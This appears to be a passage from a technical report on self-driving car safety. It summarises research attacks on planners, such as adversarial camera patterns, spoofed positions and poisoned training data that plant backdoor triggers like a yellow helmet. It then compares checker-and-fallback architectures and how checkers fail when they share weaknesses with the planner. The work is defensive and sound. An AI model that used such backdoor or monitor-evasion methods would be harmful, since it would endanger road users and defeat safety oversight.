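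Forecast errors also matter only if they change what the planner does. In *World Models as Adversaries*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on driving itself. They retrained a network that controls simulated traffic to obstruct the planner with at most two vehicles at a time. They trained it against one learned planner, Plan-R1, then used it against seven planners, both learned and rule-based, on hard scenarios from the nuPlan benchmark. The average score fell from 70.24 to 67.46 out of 100.

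Most of the loss came from slower progress and smaller safety margins. The collision component moved by less than 2 points for every planner, and for two of them it improved slightly. Plan-R1's total score fell the most, by 4.15 points, but the rule-based planners lost points too. Nie and colleagues built this traffic to train sturdier planners and kept it realistic, so it is probably weaker than an attack designed only to cause a crash. Still, the results suggest that hostile driving is more likely to delay a reasonably good planner than to make it crash.

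### Small errors in the planner's inputs

An attacker who can influence a perception system's output may need to change very little. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) tested two non-learned planners in the CARLA simulator, one based on optimisation and the other on a standard car-following formula. Their search for attacks had only query access. It could briefly remove a vehicle from the planner's object list or slightly shift the vehicle's position and direction.

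The search started from a gross error, such as a car that goes undetected for several seconds, and shortened it until the planner only just failed. It then made random changes, keeping those that improved the perception score while the planner still crashed. This score rates how well the reported objects match the real ones. Most of the resulting errors scored above the 99th percentile of a modern detector's normal scores. In one left turn, a single missed detection caused a collision, even though 389 other detections were correct, with an average position error of 6 cm.

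Following a vehicle at constant speed, as the example car does, was the hardest situation to attack. The best result there involved 63 missed detections out of 473 and an average position error of 55 cm. An assessor should nevertheless be wary of a safety case that relies on a high perception score as evidence of safe planning, because two error sequences with nearly the same score can lead to very different driving.

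Sadeghi and colleagues also tested how fragile these failures were by adding random disturbances to the errors they had found. The share that still caused a failure fell quickly, while the perception score stayed high for longer. The failures were isolated, since nearly identical inputs were mostly harmless.

Random testing is therefore unlikely to find these isolated failures. Before the search, the researchers had adjusted the system until 100 random samples of typical errors in each scenario produced no collision, yet the search still found errors that did. The isolation is mildly encouraging for defence because an attacker has to control the error precisely. An independent measurement from another sensor, or a slightly different estimate in the next planning cycle, might spoil the attack. Noise alone is not a reliable defence, though, since an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence,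 can look for errors that survive it. Isolated failures can also be numerous, and Sadeghi and colleagues could not estimate their total probability.

The planner also takes the car's own position as an input. In *Analysing Adversarial Threats to Rule-Based Local-Planning Algorithms for Autonomous Driving*, Roberts, Malayjerdi and colleagues studied OpenPlanner 2.5, a rule-based planner used in a European shuttle programme. They assumed an attacker on the car's internal network who knows how the planner scores its options. In a simple simulation without sensors, the car had to overtake a slower vehicle while the attacker falsified the car's own sideways position.

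| Sideways error | Overtakes completed | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 4.6% |
| 20 to 25 cm | 24% | 24% |
| Medium | 2% | 5% |
| About 1 m | 0% | 13% |

The smallest position error caused the most collisions. With larger errors the car usually braked in the passing lane and got stuck, so a detector that reacts only to large jumps in position would miss the most dangerous case. The absolute figures are weak evidence, because this planner failed almost half of its overtakes without any attack.

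Roberts and colleagues suggest running a second planner in parallel for redundancy. That would help only if the second planner gets its position from a different source than the first.

### Altered camera images

Attackers of end-to-end models alter the input images, because these models have no object list to falsify. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) present DERAIL, an attack on planners that score a set of candidate trajectories and follow the best one. They tested it on NAVSIM against four such planners (DiffusionDrive and three versions of GTRS), with full access to the networks.

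DrivoR also picks the candidate with the highest predicted score, although Bouzidi and colleagues did not test it. In the earlier invented example, holding speed behind the braking van scored 0.43 and braking scored 0.77. Suppose an altered image hides the van, so that the network gives the first candidate the same collision and time-to-collision scores as the second (0.99 and 0.95). Its total rises to

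0.99 × 1 × (5·0.95 + 5·1 + 2·1) / 12 ≈ 0.97

and the car drives towards the braking van. The attacker has not had to invent a dangerous trajectory, because the planner had already proposed one.

Bouzidi and colleagues tested two ways of altering camera images. In the first, the attacker controls the front camera's feed and changes every image separately, by amounts too small for a person to notice. In the second, one reusable pattern covers about half of a nearby vehicle in the image. The table shows how often the planned trajectory led to a collision for which the self-driving car was at fault. The collision rates for unaltered images differ between the two experiments because they used different sets of scenes.

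| Planner | Unaltered → altered feed | Unaltered → reusable pattern |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% → 38.4% | 1.3% → 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% → 50.7% | 9.3% → 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% → 45.0% | 2.6% → 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% → 25.8% | 0.7% → 2.9% |

(The paper's conclusion puts the highest collision rate at 60.4%, but in its results that is the share of trajectories that left the road.)

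A pattern of random colours had almost no effect on the GTRS planners and raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate only to 2.2%. The attack's aim also matters a great deal. When Bouzidi and colleagues disturbed DiffusionDrive's internal picture of the scene as strongly as they could, without aiming for a crash, the collision rate stayed at 1.0%. Testing only with that kind of disturbance would make the planner look robust.

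GTRS-Dense held up best against the altered feed. Its separate scores for collisions, staying on the road and other aspects of safety may have helped, but GTRS-Aug uses similar scores and did much worse. All of these scores come from the same altered image. None of the four planners checks the trajectory geometrically after choosing it, and Bouzidi and colleagues recommend looking into such a check.

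### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also act months before the drive, by manipulating training examples to give the model a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when a particular trigger appears. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) used the movements of other cars as the trigger, such as two cars passing the victim at the same time. Their attacker could be a labelling contractor who can change the training data but knows nothing about the training method.

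Chen and colleagues attacked driving agents in MetaDrive, a simulator that supplies the agents with ready-made measurements instead of camera images. The agents learned from a fixed set of recorded drives, and the attack poisoned 10% of the data to teach them to turn left suddenly when a trigger was present. With the trigger, the agents failed to reach their destination in 56% to 100% of runs, depending on the trigger and the difficulty of the road. Without it, they failed in 0% to 34% of runs, compared with 0% to 23% for an agent trained on clean data.

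Those figures are for one learning method. An agent that simply imitated the recorded drives was less affected, and on the hardest roads it failed about as often with the trigger (31%) as without it (35%). This is weak evidence that planners trained on human driving resist the attack, because the agent drove badly even without the trigger. Chen and colleagues also tried two defences during training. Smoothing the recorded movements cut failures from 100% to between 21% and 31% when the hidden behaviour was sudden braking, but did nothing against the left turn. Limiting the influence of unusual examples prevented neither behaviour.

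The manipulated examples need not contain a wrong driving decision. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) attacked VaViM, a world model (a network that predicts how a street scene will continue). A second network, VaVAM, plans the car's path from VaViM's internal representation. The attacker manipulated VaViM's training clips so that it learned to predict that an oncoming delivery rider in a yellow helmet would vanish from the road, but left VaVAM's training data clean.

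Shuai and colleagues inserted a rider into nuScenes images and tested the planned paths, but did not measure collisions. With 5% of the clips poisoned, the rider disappeared from the prediction and the planner carried on where it should have yielded in 86.2% of cases, compared with 12.5% with a clean world model. On ordinary scenes, the poisoned system's planning error was slightly lower than the clean system's (33.8 against 37.2), so a normal acceptance test would not have detected the poisoning.

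The trigger was not perfectly specific, so a defender could look for failures caused by similar inputs. A rider in blue clothes set off the same failure in 24.6% of cases and a yellow bicycle in 31.4%, two to three times the clean system's rate for the target rider. A defender might detect this by systematically varying the appearance of riders in tests, but would have to think of testing riders first.

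### From simulation to the road

These studies used simulators or recorded data, and some left out more of the real world than others. PlanFuzz's results probably carry over best to real roads, because the objects are ordinary, perception had to detect them in the simulated case studies, and the cause is a rule in the planner's code that would also apply on a real street. It is unclear which cars have such rules, since robotaxi companies don't publish their planners.

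The image attacks are further from working on a real road. Bouzidi and colleagues pasted their pattern into the images digitally, and a printed one would also have to work through glare, dirt and changing angles. On DiffusionDrive, the collision rate fell from 38.4% to 13.6% when one pattern had to work in every scene, and printing would probably reduce it further. NAVSIM also scores a single 4-second plan, whereas the example car makes 40 new plans in that time and could correct a bad one. Replanning could also help the attacker if the pattern stays in view and spoils every plan.

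The physical step is easier for backdoors, since an attacker can readily arrange a yellow helmet or two overtaking cars, but tampering with the training data is harder. An attacker would have to manipulate an enormous amount of data to reach five or ten per cent of everything a large fleet records. That share is more realistic when a developer adapts an existing model with a small outside dataset, which is the case Shuai and colleagues consider.

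Outside research, the cone protests are a clear case of people deliberately stopping driverless cars by exploiting their caution. There seems to be no well-documented case of someone causing a crash on a public road with an altered image, a rehearsed manoeuvre or a planner backdoor. The motives in the studies are also hypothetical. Wan and colleagues, for example, suggest that a company might want to damage a competitor's reputation. The lack of cases is fairly weak evidence that such attacks are difficult or unattractive, because a crash caused by a pattern on a van could easily pass for an ordinary perception failure. Investigators would need the original sensor recordings to tell the difference, so the car should keep them.

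### Requirements for the example car

It makes sense to set requirements by how easy an attack is and how much harm it could do, even where nobody has seen it on a road. For the example car, they could look like this:

- No arrangement of ordinary objects, and no lawful driving by others, may lead the car into a collision that it could have avoided. The same situations arise by accident, so the car needs this protection anyway.
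- The car may sometimes stop needlessly, but there must be a limit on how long it stands there, and someone must be able to move it. A car stuck in front of a fire station is a danger to people who are nowhere near it.
- A pattern that hides the van from all four cameras must not cause a collision. If the van stopped dead, the car would need 19 m of its 30 m gap for braking, which leaves 11 m, or about seven planning cycles, for a sensor other than a camera to detect the van and for the brakes to respond.
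- Conventional security has to keep intruders out of the camera feed and the internal network. In case it fails, the second channel needs its own source for the car's position and speed.
- The developer must be able to trace every training example to its supplier, and the planner and the obstacle detector in the second channel should not depend on the same labelling contractor. Testing the finished planner cannot rule out a trigger that nobody thought of.

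An attacker who can install software in both channels is outside this threat model, because no arrangement of the two channels would help.

The first two requirements conflict. A checker and an attack detector reduce the risk of a collision, but each adds another way for the car to be stopped, and an attacker who only wants it to stop can try to trigger either one. A sudden stop in city traffic can also endanger the driver behind.

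## Choosing a monitoring and fallback architecture

When two components disagree about what the car should do, the architecture determines which one the steering and brakes follow, so it affects both how often the car hits something and how often it stops for no reason. Engineers mostly choose among identical copies of the planner, several different planners that vote, a planner with a checker and a fallback, and two complete driving systems with an arbiter. The channels become more independent in roughly that order. To compare the options, suppose the van ahead of the example car brakes hard at the start of a planning cycle.

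### Identical copies

Three computers run the same learned planner on the same camera images, and each produces a trajectory that brakes behind a van. A voter compares the trajectories and controls which one the car follows, choosing one that at least two computers agree on. Healthy computers should produce the same numbers apart from small rounding differences, so the comparison is easy.

Ghadhab, Junges and colleagues worked with BMW to analyse a triple design of this kind in *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019). The design is an example, not a description of BMW's cars. Each of the three paths meets ASIL B, and the voter meets ASIL D. Ghadhab and colleagues also note that running all the redundant paths on one computer would defeat the purpose of the redundancy.

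Running three identical copies of the planner protects the car against random hardware faults. It does not protect against a mistake in the algorithm they share, as Bansal, Yu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Synergistic Redundancy*. If a pattern on a van's doors hides the van from one copy, the other two miss it as well, and all three vote to hold the car's speed.

In another design analysed by Ghadhab and colleagues, the main path detects its own hardware failures and a switch then activates a fallback. This design has much the same gap, even if the fallback runs different software. If the planner works exactly as built but drives into the van, the main path detects no hardware failure, so the switch never activates the fallback. The fallback is also in cold standby, meaning it starts only when needed. The example car travels 15 m for every second the fallback takes to start.

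### Voting on trajectories

Three different planners share fewer mistakes than three copies of one planner, but their outputs are much harder to compare, since good planners can choose different manoeuvres. A voter could count trajectories as agreeing if they stay within a set distance of each other, but that distance is hard to choose. Suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s and two planners both brake at 6 m/s², one 0.3 seconds later than the other. Their stopping points differ by 15 × 0.3 = 4.5 m, and with 30 m of room both plans are safe. A tolerance of 4.5 m in every direction would accept both, but it would also treat staying in the lane and moving into the next lane as the same plan, because lanes are only about 3.5 m apart. The engineer could set a tighter tolerance to the side, but with less room ahead, 4.5 m along the road can also be the difference between stopping behind a van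 and hitting it.

The result of the vote can also change from one planning cycle to the next. If passing on the left wins one vote and braking wins the next, the car does neither properly. The voter could keep its earlier choice, but it would need rules for when to abandon that choice, and with enough of these rules the voter itself becomes a fourth planner.

A vote among three planners' trajectories protects against one planner's mistake only when the other two happen to choose similar plans. It misses any mistake that two planners share, and it can fail even when no planner has made a mistake.

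In *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz attribute the difficulty to majority voting itself. They are the chief executive and chief technology officer of Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems. They point out that a majority is defined only for yes-or-no decisions. Three sensors can vote on whether to brake hard, but three systems that each predict where the lane runs cannot settle its position by majority vote.

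### Voting on whether to brake

In BMW's example of a partly blocked lane, the architecture avoids the problem by using a vote only for a yes-or-no question. In the simplified version that Werling and colleagues describe, a comfort channel plans the ordinary drive. Radar, camera and laser channels separately track what is in the lane and check whether the car is keeping a safe distance for its speed. If the van stops and at least two of these three channels find the distance too short, they request emergency braking. An arbiter carries out the request unless the comfort channel is already responding sufficiently.

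The comfort channel thus has authority in normal driving, and any two sensor channels can overrule it. It carries no safety-critical load, so in principle a learned planner could fill that role. (The sensor channels use neural networks too, for tracking.)

This design protects against a bad plan from the comfort channel and against a missed or phantom object in any one sensor. Dangers that braking cannot remove, such as drifting into oncoming traffic, need another layer of protection. Two sensors can also be wrong together. Werling and colleagues mention that radar and laser algorithms both sometimes struggle to separate a stationary object from the background, so they could both miss a stopped van and outvote the camera that detected it.

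BMW describes a slightly more complicated architecture for its actual product, the Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The comfort channel respects safety limits calculated from all the sensors combined. The car switches to a safe fallback trajectory if its current state violates two or more of the limits calculated from individual sensors. The car uses this vote only to decide when to switch, and the fallback trajectory is ready without one.

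Voting can also take place inside perception. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) adds a voter to a perception system made of AI models, along with a simpler non-AI path for scenes unlike anything in the training data.

### A planner with a checker and a fallback

Control engineers paired untrusted controllers with trusted ones before learned planners existed. Their Simplex design has a high-performance controller, a simpler high-assurance controller, and a decision module that switches to the simpler one when the system approaches an unsafe state. Its uses include aircraft stability control.

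*Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles* (Lin, Mitsch and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to a neural network driving a simulated racing car. In every control cycle, a monitor tests the network's command before the car carries it out. If the command could soon take the car into an obstacle or off the track, a fallback controller steers back towards a state that the monitor had found safe. If the command only makes the next waypoint unreachable, the network keeps control. Lin and colleagues added this tolerance because a fallback that reacts to every small violation keeps interrupting the drive. The safety guarantee depends on a correct monitor and a sufficiently accurate model of how the car moves.

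Simplex does not fit a complete self-driving car very well, because its safety controller must be able to do all the driving alone. Bansal and colleagues note that nobody has built such a controller for a car without essentially duplicating the driving software. The car industry's usual variant, doer/checker/fallback, therefore requires the fallback only to bring the car to a safe state. The doer is the learned planner, and the checker tests its trajectory.

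In each planning cycle, the learned planner proposes a trajectory while the fallback, running on a second computer, updates its own list of objects and prepares a trajectory that stops the vehicle in its lane. If the planner's proposal passes the checker, a switch sends it to the steering and brakes. Otherwise, the switch sends the fallback's trajectory. The planner's trajectory is used in almost every cycle. Planning and checking must together finish within 0.1 seconds, so a longer check leaves less time for planning.

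Ghadhab and colleagues analysed an architecture with uneven ASIL decomposition, in which the nominal path needs only ordinary quality management and a simpler safety path carries the full ASIL D requirement. The safety path runs continuously in hot standby and supplies the range within which the planner's trajectory must lie.

This arrangement can catch the results of hardware faults, gaps in training and attacks, because the checker tests the trajectory regardless of what produced it. It fails if the checker accepts a dangerous trajectory, for example because its own sensors missed the van. It also fails if the checker rejects the trajectory too late for the fallback to stop the vehicle in time.

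*SafetyNet* (2021) compared a learned planner with and without a fallback layer in simulation. The layer cut collisions by 95%, close calls by 40% and uncomfortable braking by 92%, but overly passive driving rose by 29.5%. The fallback took over mainly when the planned trajectory went off the drivable surface, ran into another vehicle's predicted path or a stationary obstacle, left an infeasible gap, or needed impossibly abrupt steering. These are mostly errors in choosing a path, so the result is better evidence that a fallback layer helps with bad plans than that it helps with vehicles the sensors miss.

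Fraunhofer's *Architectures for Safe Automated Driving* (2024) summarises an industry comparison by The Autonomous, a group started by the supplier TTTech Auto. Its members rated architectures on availability, reliability, scalability, simplicity, cybersecurity and the handling of performance limits. The designs they found most suitable all used doer/checker/fallback, and they considered making the subsystems sufficiently independent a key challenge. The ratings were qualitative, so they do not measure how much safer an architecture makes the car.

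Some companies describe similar designs for vehicles on the road or in development. Plus (2025), which develops driverless lorries, claims that its "Guardrails" software rejects unsafe trajectories from an end-to-end model. If no valid option remains, the lorry makes a controlled stop. A separate redundant system covers hardware failures.

Waymo made a comparable claim in August 2026. Its independent onboard validation layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. Unlike the high-assurance part of Simplex, the layer is itself AI-based. A learned checker may detect violations that are hard to write as rules, but an assessor cannot verify it as they would a short geometric calculation. The assessor would also need to know whether the layer has its own source for the positions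 of other vehicles.

### Synergistic Redundancy

Bansal and colleagues designed Synergistic Redundancy for failures in which the driving software fails to detect an obstacle. A mission layer uses neural networks for ordinary driving. A safety layer contains only software that engineers can analyse and verify, and it can override the mission layer. In their simulation, the mission layer was the driving system Apollo 5.0, and the safety layer found obstacles by grouping laser measurements geometrically, without classifying them.

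The geometric method comes with an explicit guarantee. With the laser scanner in their simulator, it always detects an obstacle of height y at distance x (both in metres) if

y ≥ 0.037x − 0.034

At 30 m the obstacle has to be at least 1.08 m tall, so the van is tall enough. For the rear of an ordinary car, Bansal and colleagues use a height of 0.75 m, which gives a guaranteed range of about 21.2 m. The example car needs 18.75 m to brake from 15 m/s. With a safety margin of 0.1 m, that leaves 2.3 m, or about 0.16 seconds of travel, for computing and brake response. If these take two planning cycles, the car has to drive more slowly for the guarantee to hold.

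In each cycle, the safety layer compares its obstacles with the mission layer's. If the mission layer has missed an obstacle and a collision is possible, the safety layer applies the emergency brake. If the missed obstacle is harmless, the safety layer only informs the mission layer. In bad weather, the safety layer lowers the speed limit because the laser's range shrinks. A rule of thumb from Bansal and colleagues reduces the maximum safe speed to about a third in haze and a tenth in dense fog. If the lower limit is not enough but the mission layer has not missed anything critical, the safety layer can direct it to pull over, which is gentler than an emergency stop.

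The design has gaps that matter for the example car. It compares lists of objects, which an end-to-end model such as DrivoR does not produce. It would also not override a planner that detects the van and drives into it anyway. The laser guarantee assumes that every beam returns from the first obstacle it meets, and Bansal and colleagues exclude attacks that feed the scanner false returns. In their tests, both layers ran on the same computer, although the design calls for isolating them.

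Another concern is that the layers' cooperation, which gives the design its name, could make them more likely to miss the same object. The safety layer can direct the mission layer's search for obstacles, which may improve detection and save computing time. If the two layers did tend to miss the same objects, the safety layer's guarantee would still hold, but the engineer would have less reason to estimate the chance of both failing by multiplying their failure rates.

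### The Primary-Guardian-Fallback rule

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz propose a rule that extends majority voting to decisions with more than two possible answers. A primary system and a fallback each produce an answer, and a guardian checks whether the primary's answer is valid. If it passes, the car uses it. Otherwise the car uses the fallback's. In Mobileye's description, the primary and fallback are both self-driving systems that produce trajectories, while the guardian only evaluates the primary's trajectory.

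For a yes-or-no decision, this arrangement is the same as a two-out-of-three vote. For example, the camera could be the primary, the radar the guardian and the laser scanner the fallback. If the camera and radar agree, their answer is the majority. If they disagree, the laser scanner's answer must match one of theirs, so it is the majority answer.

The slides also state a theorem: if each system fails with probability at most ε, and the failures are independent, the combined system fails with a probability of order ε². They give no proof, but it is short. Say that the primary or the fallback fails if its trajectory is unsafe, and that the guardian fails if it accepts an unsafe trajectory or rejects a safe one. The car can end up following an unsafe trajectory in only three ways:

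- The primary's trajectory is unsafe and the guardian accepts it.
- The primary's trajectory is unsafe, the guardian rejects it, and the fallback's trajectory is unsafe too.
- The primary's trajectory is safe, the guardian rejects it, and the fallback's trajectory is unsafe.

At least two systems have failed in every case. If p, g and f are the failure probabilities of primary, guardian and fallback, and the failures are independent, the total is

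pg + p(1 − g)f + (1 − p)gf = pg + pf + gf − 2pgf

Since none of the three probabilities exceeds ε, this is at most 3ε², which proves the theorem. The same formula applies to BMW's vote among three sensors. With ε = 1/1000, the combined system fails at most 3 times in a million.

### What shared failures do to the theorem

The theorem needs a stronger form of independence than it may seem to. Suppose the primary produces one unsafe trajectory in 1,000, and the guardian accepts every trajectory. The guardian is wrong once in 1,000 cases, so its failure rate is also ε. But all of its errors coincide with the primary's, so the car fails as often as it would without a guardian.

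An overall error rate is therefore almost useless for judging a checker. An assessor needs its miss rate m, measured on unsafe trajectories, and its false alarm rate a, measured on safe ones. The probability of failure is then

pm + p(1 − m)f + (1 − p)af

With p = a = f = 1/1000 and m = 10%, the total is about 1.02 × 10⁻⁴, nearly all of it from the first term, pm. The fallback's rate f needs similar care, because the car uses the fallback in scenes where the planner failed, and the fallback will probably do worse there than its average on ordinary roads.

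Failures that defeat all three systems at once also limit how much the combination improves when each system improves. In the beta-factor model they contribute βε, which shrinks only in proportion to ε. With ε = 1/1000 and β = 5%, making every system ten times better would make the combination only about ten times better. Without these shared failures, it would be a hundred times better.

An attacker who can make the primary fail at will sets p to 1, so the theorem's formula becomes g + f − gf. With g = f = 1/1000, the car fails about twice in 1,000 attacks, provided the attack does not affect the guardian or the fallback. If the attack also hides the van from the guardian, the car has no protection left.

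The worst case is a weakness shared by the planner and the checker, because the checker then accepts the trajectories it should stop. It is almost as bad if the planner and the fallback share a weakness, since the car then rejects one dangerous plan and follows another.

Sharing sensors between checker and fallback does much less harm. If both miss the van, the checker accepts whatever the planner proposes, and the car crashes only if the planner is also wrong. Even a fallback whose own sensors detected the van would not help, because the checker would never trigger it. The main risk is that both detect a phantom object. The checker then rejects a good plan and the fallback brakes unnecessarily, which could cause a rear-end collision.

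Training one large network on all the sensors together can waste their redundancy. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz show this with an artificial example in which three sensors have independent errors of rate ε, and two of them (standing for radar and laser) are much easier to learn from than the camera. Networks trained separately and combined by majority vote reach an error of order ε², while a single network trained end to end stays at an error of ε for about T/ε, where T is the time needed to learn the camera task alone. With ε = 1/1000, that is a thousand times as long. The camera helps only in the rare examples where radar and laser disagree, so training does little to make the network learn from it. The example is deliberately simple and supports the kind of system Mobileye sells, and it doesn't show how often this problem occurs in real driving networks.

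### Two driving stacks and an arbiter

In the most independent arrangement, two complete driving systems each plan the whole trip, and an arbiter evaluates their trajectories and sends one to the steering and brakes. If a van ahead brakes, for example, one system might plan to stop and the other to pass on the left. Neither system has permanent authority, so the car's response depends on which trajectory the arbiter selects.

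*E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート AI技術の開発から社会実装 サプライチェーンの変化まで* (2026), a conference report in the online edition of Nikkei Business, describes such a design from a talk by NVIDIA's Matt Cragun. A conventional "classical stack" and a "reasoning stack" each generate a trajectory, and an arbitration layer evaluates both and selects one in real time. Cragun also introduced Alpamayo 2 Super, a driving model with 34 billion parameters that NVIDIA compresses to about 2 billion for use in a car.

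NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* likewise says that independent safety checks accompany Alpamayo. All of these are company claims. An assessor would still have to determine how much the stacks share, since both build on the same in-car computing platform and operating system. NVIDIA points to a hypervisor, software that isolates safety-critical functions from faults elsewhere on the computer. This can stop one program's crash from causing others to fail, but it does not help if both stacks misread the same image.

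It is not obvious that a second full stack makes the car safer than a good checker and a simple fallback would. Suppose the two stacks produce unsafe trajectories with probabilities p and f, and the arbiter chooses wrongly with probability a when exactly one of them is unsafe. If the failures are independent, the car follows an unsafe trajectory with probability

pf + a[p(1 − f) + f(1 − p)] = pf + ap + af − 2apf

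The Primary-Guardian-Fallback formula also applies here, with the arbiter in place of the guardian. A complete second stack may have a larger f than a fallback that only has to stop the vehicle.

The clearer advantage is that the car can continue its journey when one stack fails. *The Safety Shell* (2023) found in numerical case studies that a related design, with several channels and an arbiter, was at least as safe as the alternatives and kept automated driving available more of the time. Such an arbiter handles a wrong plan or a total failure in one stack, but it misses dangers that neither stack detects and can choose the worse plan if its own information is wrong.

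### The choice for the example car

The table compares the options for a car in city traffic. The entries on independence assume that the engineer has removed the shared causes found in the audit.

| Architecture | Independence | Cost | Availability | Resistance to a corrupted shared input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | Hardware only | Extra computers, but no new software | High after a computer fault | None, since all copies make the same mistake |
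| Different planners that vote on trajectories | Moderate, and low if they share training data | Several planners to develop and run | Poor, since safe plans may not form a majority | Low if they use the same images |
| Three sensor channels that vote on braking | High between sensors, except in conditions that affect several | Three perception channels | Good, since one phantom object cannot stop the car | Good if only one sensor is affected |
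| Planner, checker and fallback | High if checker and fallback have their own sensors and computer | One simpler extra channel | Moderate, since a rejection may end the trip | Good if the planner's inputs do not reach the checker, otherwise poor |
| Two full stacks and an arbiter | Potentially the highest | Two complete systems and an arbiter | High, since either stack can continue | Good only if the stacks and the arbiter use different inputs |

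For the example car, a planner with a checker and a fallback is the most sensible choice. The threat model requires the car to survive a pattern that hides the van from all four cameras, which rules out copies of one planner and any vote among camera-based planners. Two full stacks could meet the requirement, but the arbiter would still need a way to recognise the dangerous plan without cameras. Both designs therefore need most of a checker, so it makes sense to build the checker first. An operator with a large driverless fleet might later add a second full stack, because needless stops in a city block traffic and may require someone to move the car.

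The learned planner keeps its four cameras and its own computer. The checker and the fallback share a second computer, a radar and a laser scanner, with a separate power supply and their own measurement of the car's speed. The planner might well drive better with the radar and laser data too, but a fault in either sensor, or an attack on it, could then mislead both the planner and the checker. The attack detector sends its alarms to the same switch as the checker, so only one component selects the trajectory the car follows. Since every trajectory passes through this switch, it has to be simple enough to develop to the strictest safety level.

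Each computer also needs a defined response to the other's failure. If the planner's computer stops sending trajectories, the fallback brings the car to a stop. If the second computer fails, nothing is checking the planner, so the planner should begin a minimal-risk manoeuvre immediately, even though its driving appears normal.

The main weakness of this choice is that radar and laser algorithms can both mistake a stationary vehicle for part of the background, as Werling and colleagues describe. Geometric detection like that in Synergistic Redundancy should help, because it does not need to recognise what an object is. If the van brakes to a halt, the checker will also have tracked it while it was moving. But if the van swerves around a broken-down car that it had been hiding from view, the checker has not tracked that car before and has to detect it from a few laser and radar measurements.

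## Building a checker for planned trajectories

The checker must detect obstacles, such as a broken-down car, and use the list of obstacles to decide within a few hundredths of a second whether the self-driving car may follow a proposed trajectory. The decision involves mostly short arithmetic, which engineers can verify line by line. Guan and colleagues expect practical end-to-end systems to need such runtime checks, because the public evidence for these systems' safety consists mostly of benchmark scores.

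*Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (Stahl, Eicher and colleagues, 2020) describes the Supervisor, a checker from the Technical University of Munich that the team tried on the planner of a self-driving racing car. The Supervisor treats the planner as a black box, so a company can retrain the planner without rewriting the checker, though the new planner may make different mistakes. Every trajectory must pass through the Supervisor to get from the planner to the controller.

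To decide what to test, Stahl and colleagues examined what could go wrong at every interface between the car and its surroundings. They arrived at six criteria: perception must have recognised all objects, the car must not cause a collision, and the trajectory must match the car's real position, stay within the grip of the tyres, stay within the limits of the vehicle and follow the rules of the road. They say that this method cannot guarantee a complete list.

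### Timing and physical limits

The checker first tests whether a complete, recent trajectory has arrived, because this test needs the least computation. In *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, Moller, Neher and colleagues (2025) extended the Supervisor with a "time safeguard". If no valid trajectory arrives within a set time, the Supervisor returns a negative verdict, whether the planner has crashed or is merely slow. They cite a benchmark response time of 0.1 seconds for a self-driving car, compared with 0.7 to 1.5 seconds for a human driver. Since 0.1 seconds is exactly one planning cycle for the example car, a limit that tight would reject every slightly late message. The engineer might therefore allow two cycles, in which the car travels 3 m.

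Each trajectory should carry the time at which the cameras took the images it was computed from. Arrival time alone is not enough, because a partly frozen planner could send a new message every cycle but compute each one from the same old image. If the trajectory uses map coordinates, comparing its starting point with the car's actual position also helps. At 15 m/s, a plan that is 0.3 seconds old starts 4.5 m behind the car. If the coordinates are relative to the car, every plan starts at zero, so only the timestamp shows the plan's age.

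Moller and colleagues ran their checks on a separate real-time processor, which took 1.1 milliseconds per trajectory on average and 1.2 at most. A desktop processor averaged 0.17 milliseconds, but its slowest check took 1.5. The real-time processor is the better choice because engineers have to plan for the worst case. A real checker would take at least this long, though. The prototype has no collision check yet, partly because the real-time processor is too weak for a full one, and it was tested on recorded trajectories without a fallback.

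Next comes physical feasibility. The Munich prototype limits acceleration and steering, and its steering limit is

|κ| ≤ tan(δ) / L

where κ is the curvature of the path, δ the largest steering angle and L the distance between the axles. With δ = 35° and L = 2.9 m, the tightest turn has a radius of about 4 m. Driving that turn at 15 m/s would take a sideways acceleration of 54 m/s², more than five times gravity, so at city speeds this limit catches very little. The tyres give out long before the steering does. Stahl and colleagues therefore test braking and cornering together. In its simplest form, the condition is

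√(a² + (v²κ)²) ≤ μg

where a is the braking or acceleration, v the speed, μ the friction coefficient of the road and g gravity. On dry asphalt with μ = 0.8, the right-hand side is 7.8 m/s². If the example car brakes at 6 m/s², it has 5.1 m/s² left for cornering, enough for a bend with a radius of 44 m. On a wet road with μ = 0.5, the limit is 4.9 m/s² and the car cannot brake at 6 m/s² even in a straight line.

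The checker thus needs to know the friction, and Stahl and colleagues assume that it does. They suggest underestimating friction to be safe. This works for corners, but in an emergency stop, a checker that underestimates friction could reject the hard braking the car needs.

### Road, traffic and rules

To test whether the car stays within the drivable area, the checker lays the outline of the whole car over a map at every point of the trajectory, because a rear wheel can cross the kerb while the car's centre stays on the road. In *SafetyNet*, most trajectories that left the lane came from a learned planner that cut corners too closely. The test also needs an accurate position for the car, since the most dangerous position errors that Roberts and colleagues found were only 20 to 25 cm.

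*SafetyNet* looks for collisions by drawing the car's planned positions and other road users' predicted positions on a grid and searching for overlaps. It also checks the distance, the time to collision and the time gap to the vehicle ahead.

How well such a check works can depend on the speeds it covers and how far ahead it looks. *Mosaic* (2026) combines a rule-based planner with a learned one. Both came with the same built-in check, which triggers an emergency brake only if it predicts an at-fault collision within 2 seconds and the car is moving at less than 5 m/s. *Mosaic* replaces both copies with one shared check that works at any speed and records which planner's proposal failed and why, but it still looks only 2 seconds ahead. Braking at the 4.05 m/s² that the two planners use, a car needs 27.8 m to stop from 15 m/s, slightly less than the 30 m it covers in 2 seconds. Above about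 16 m/s, a car that starts braking 2 seconds from a stationary obstacle can't stop in time.

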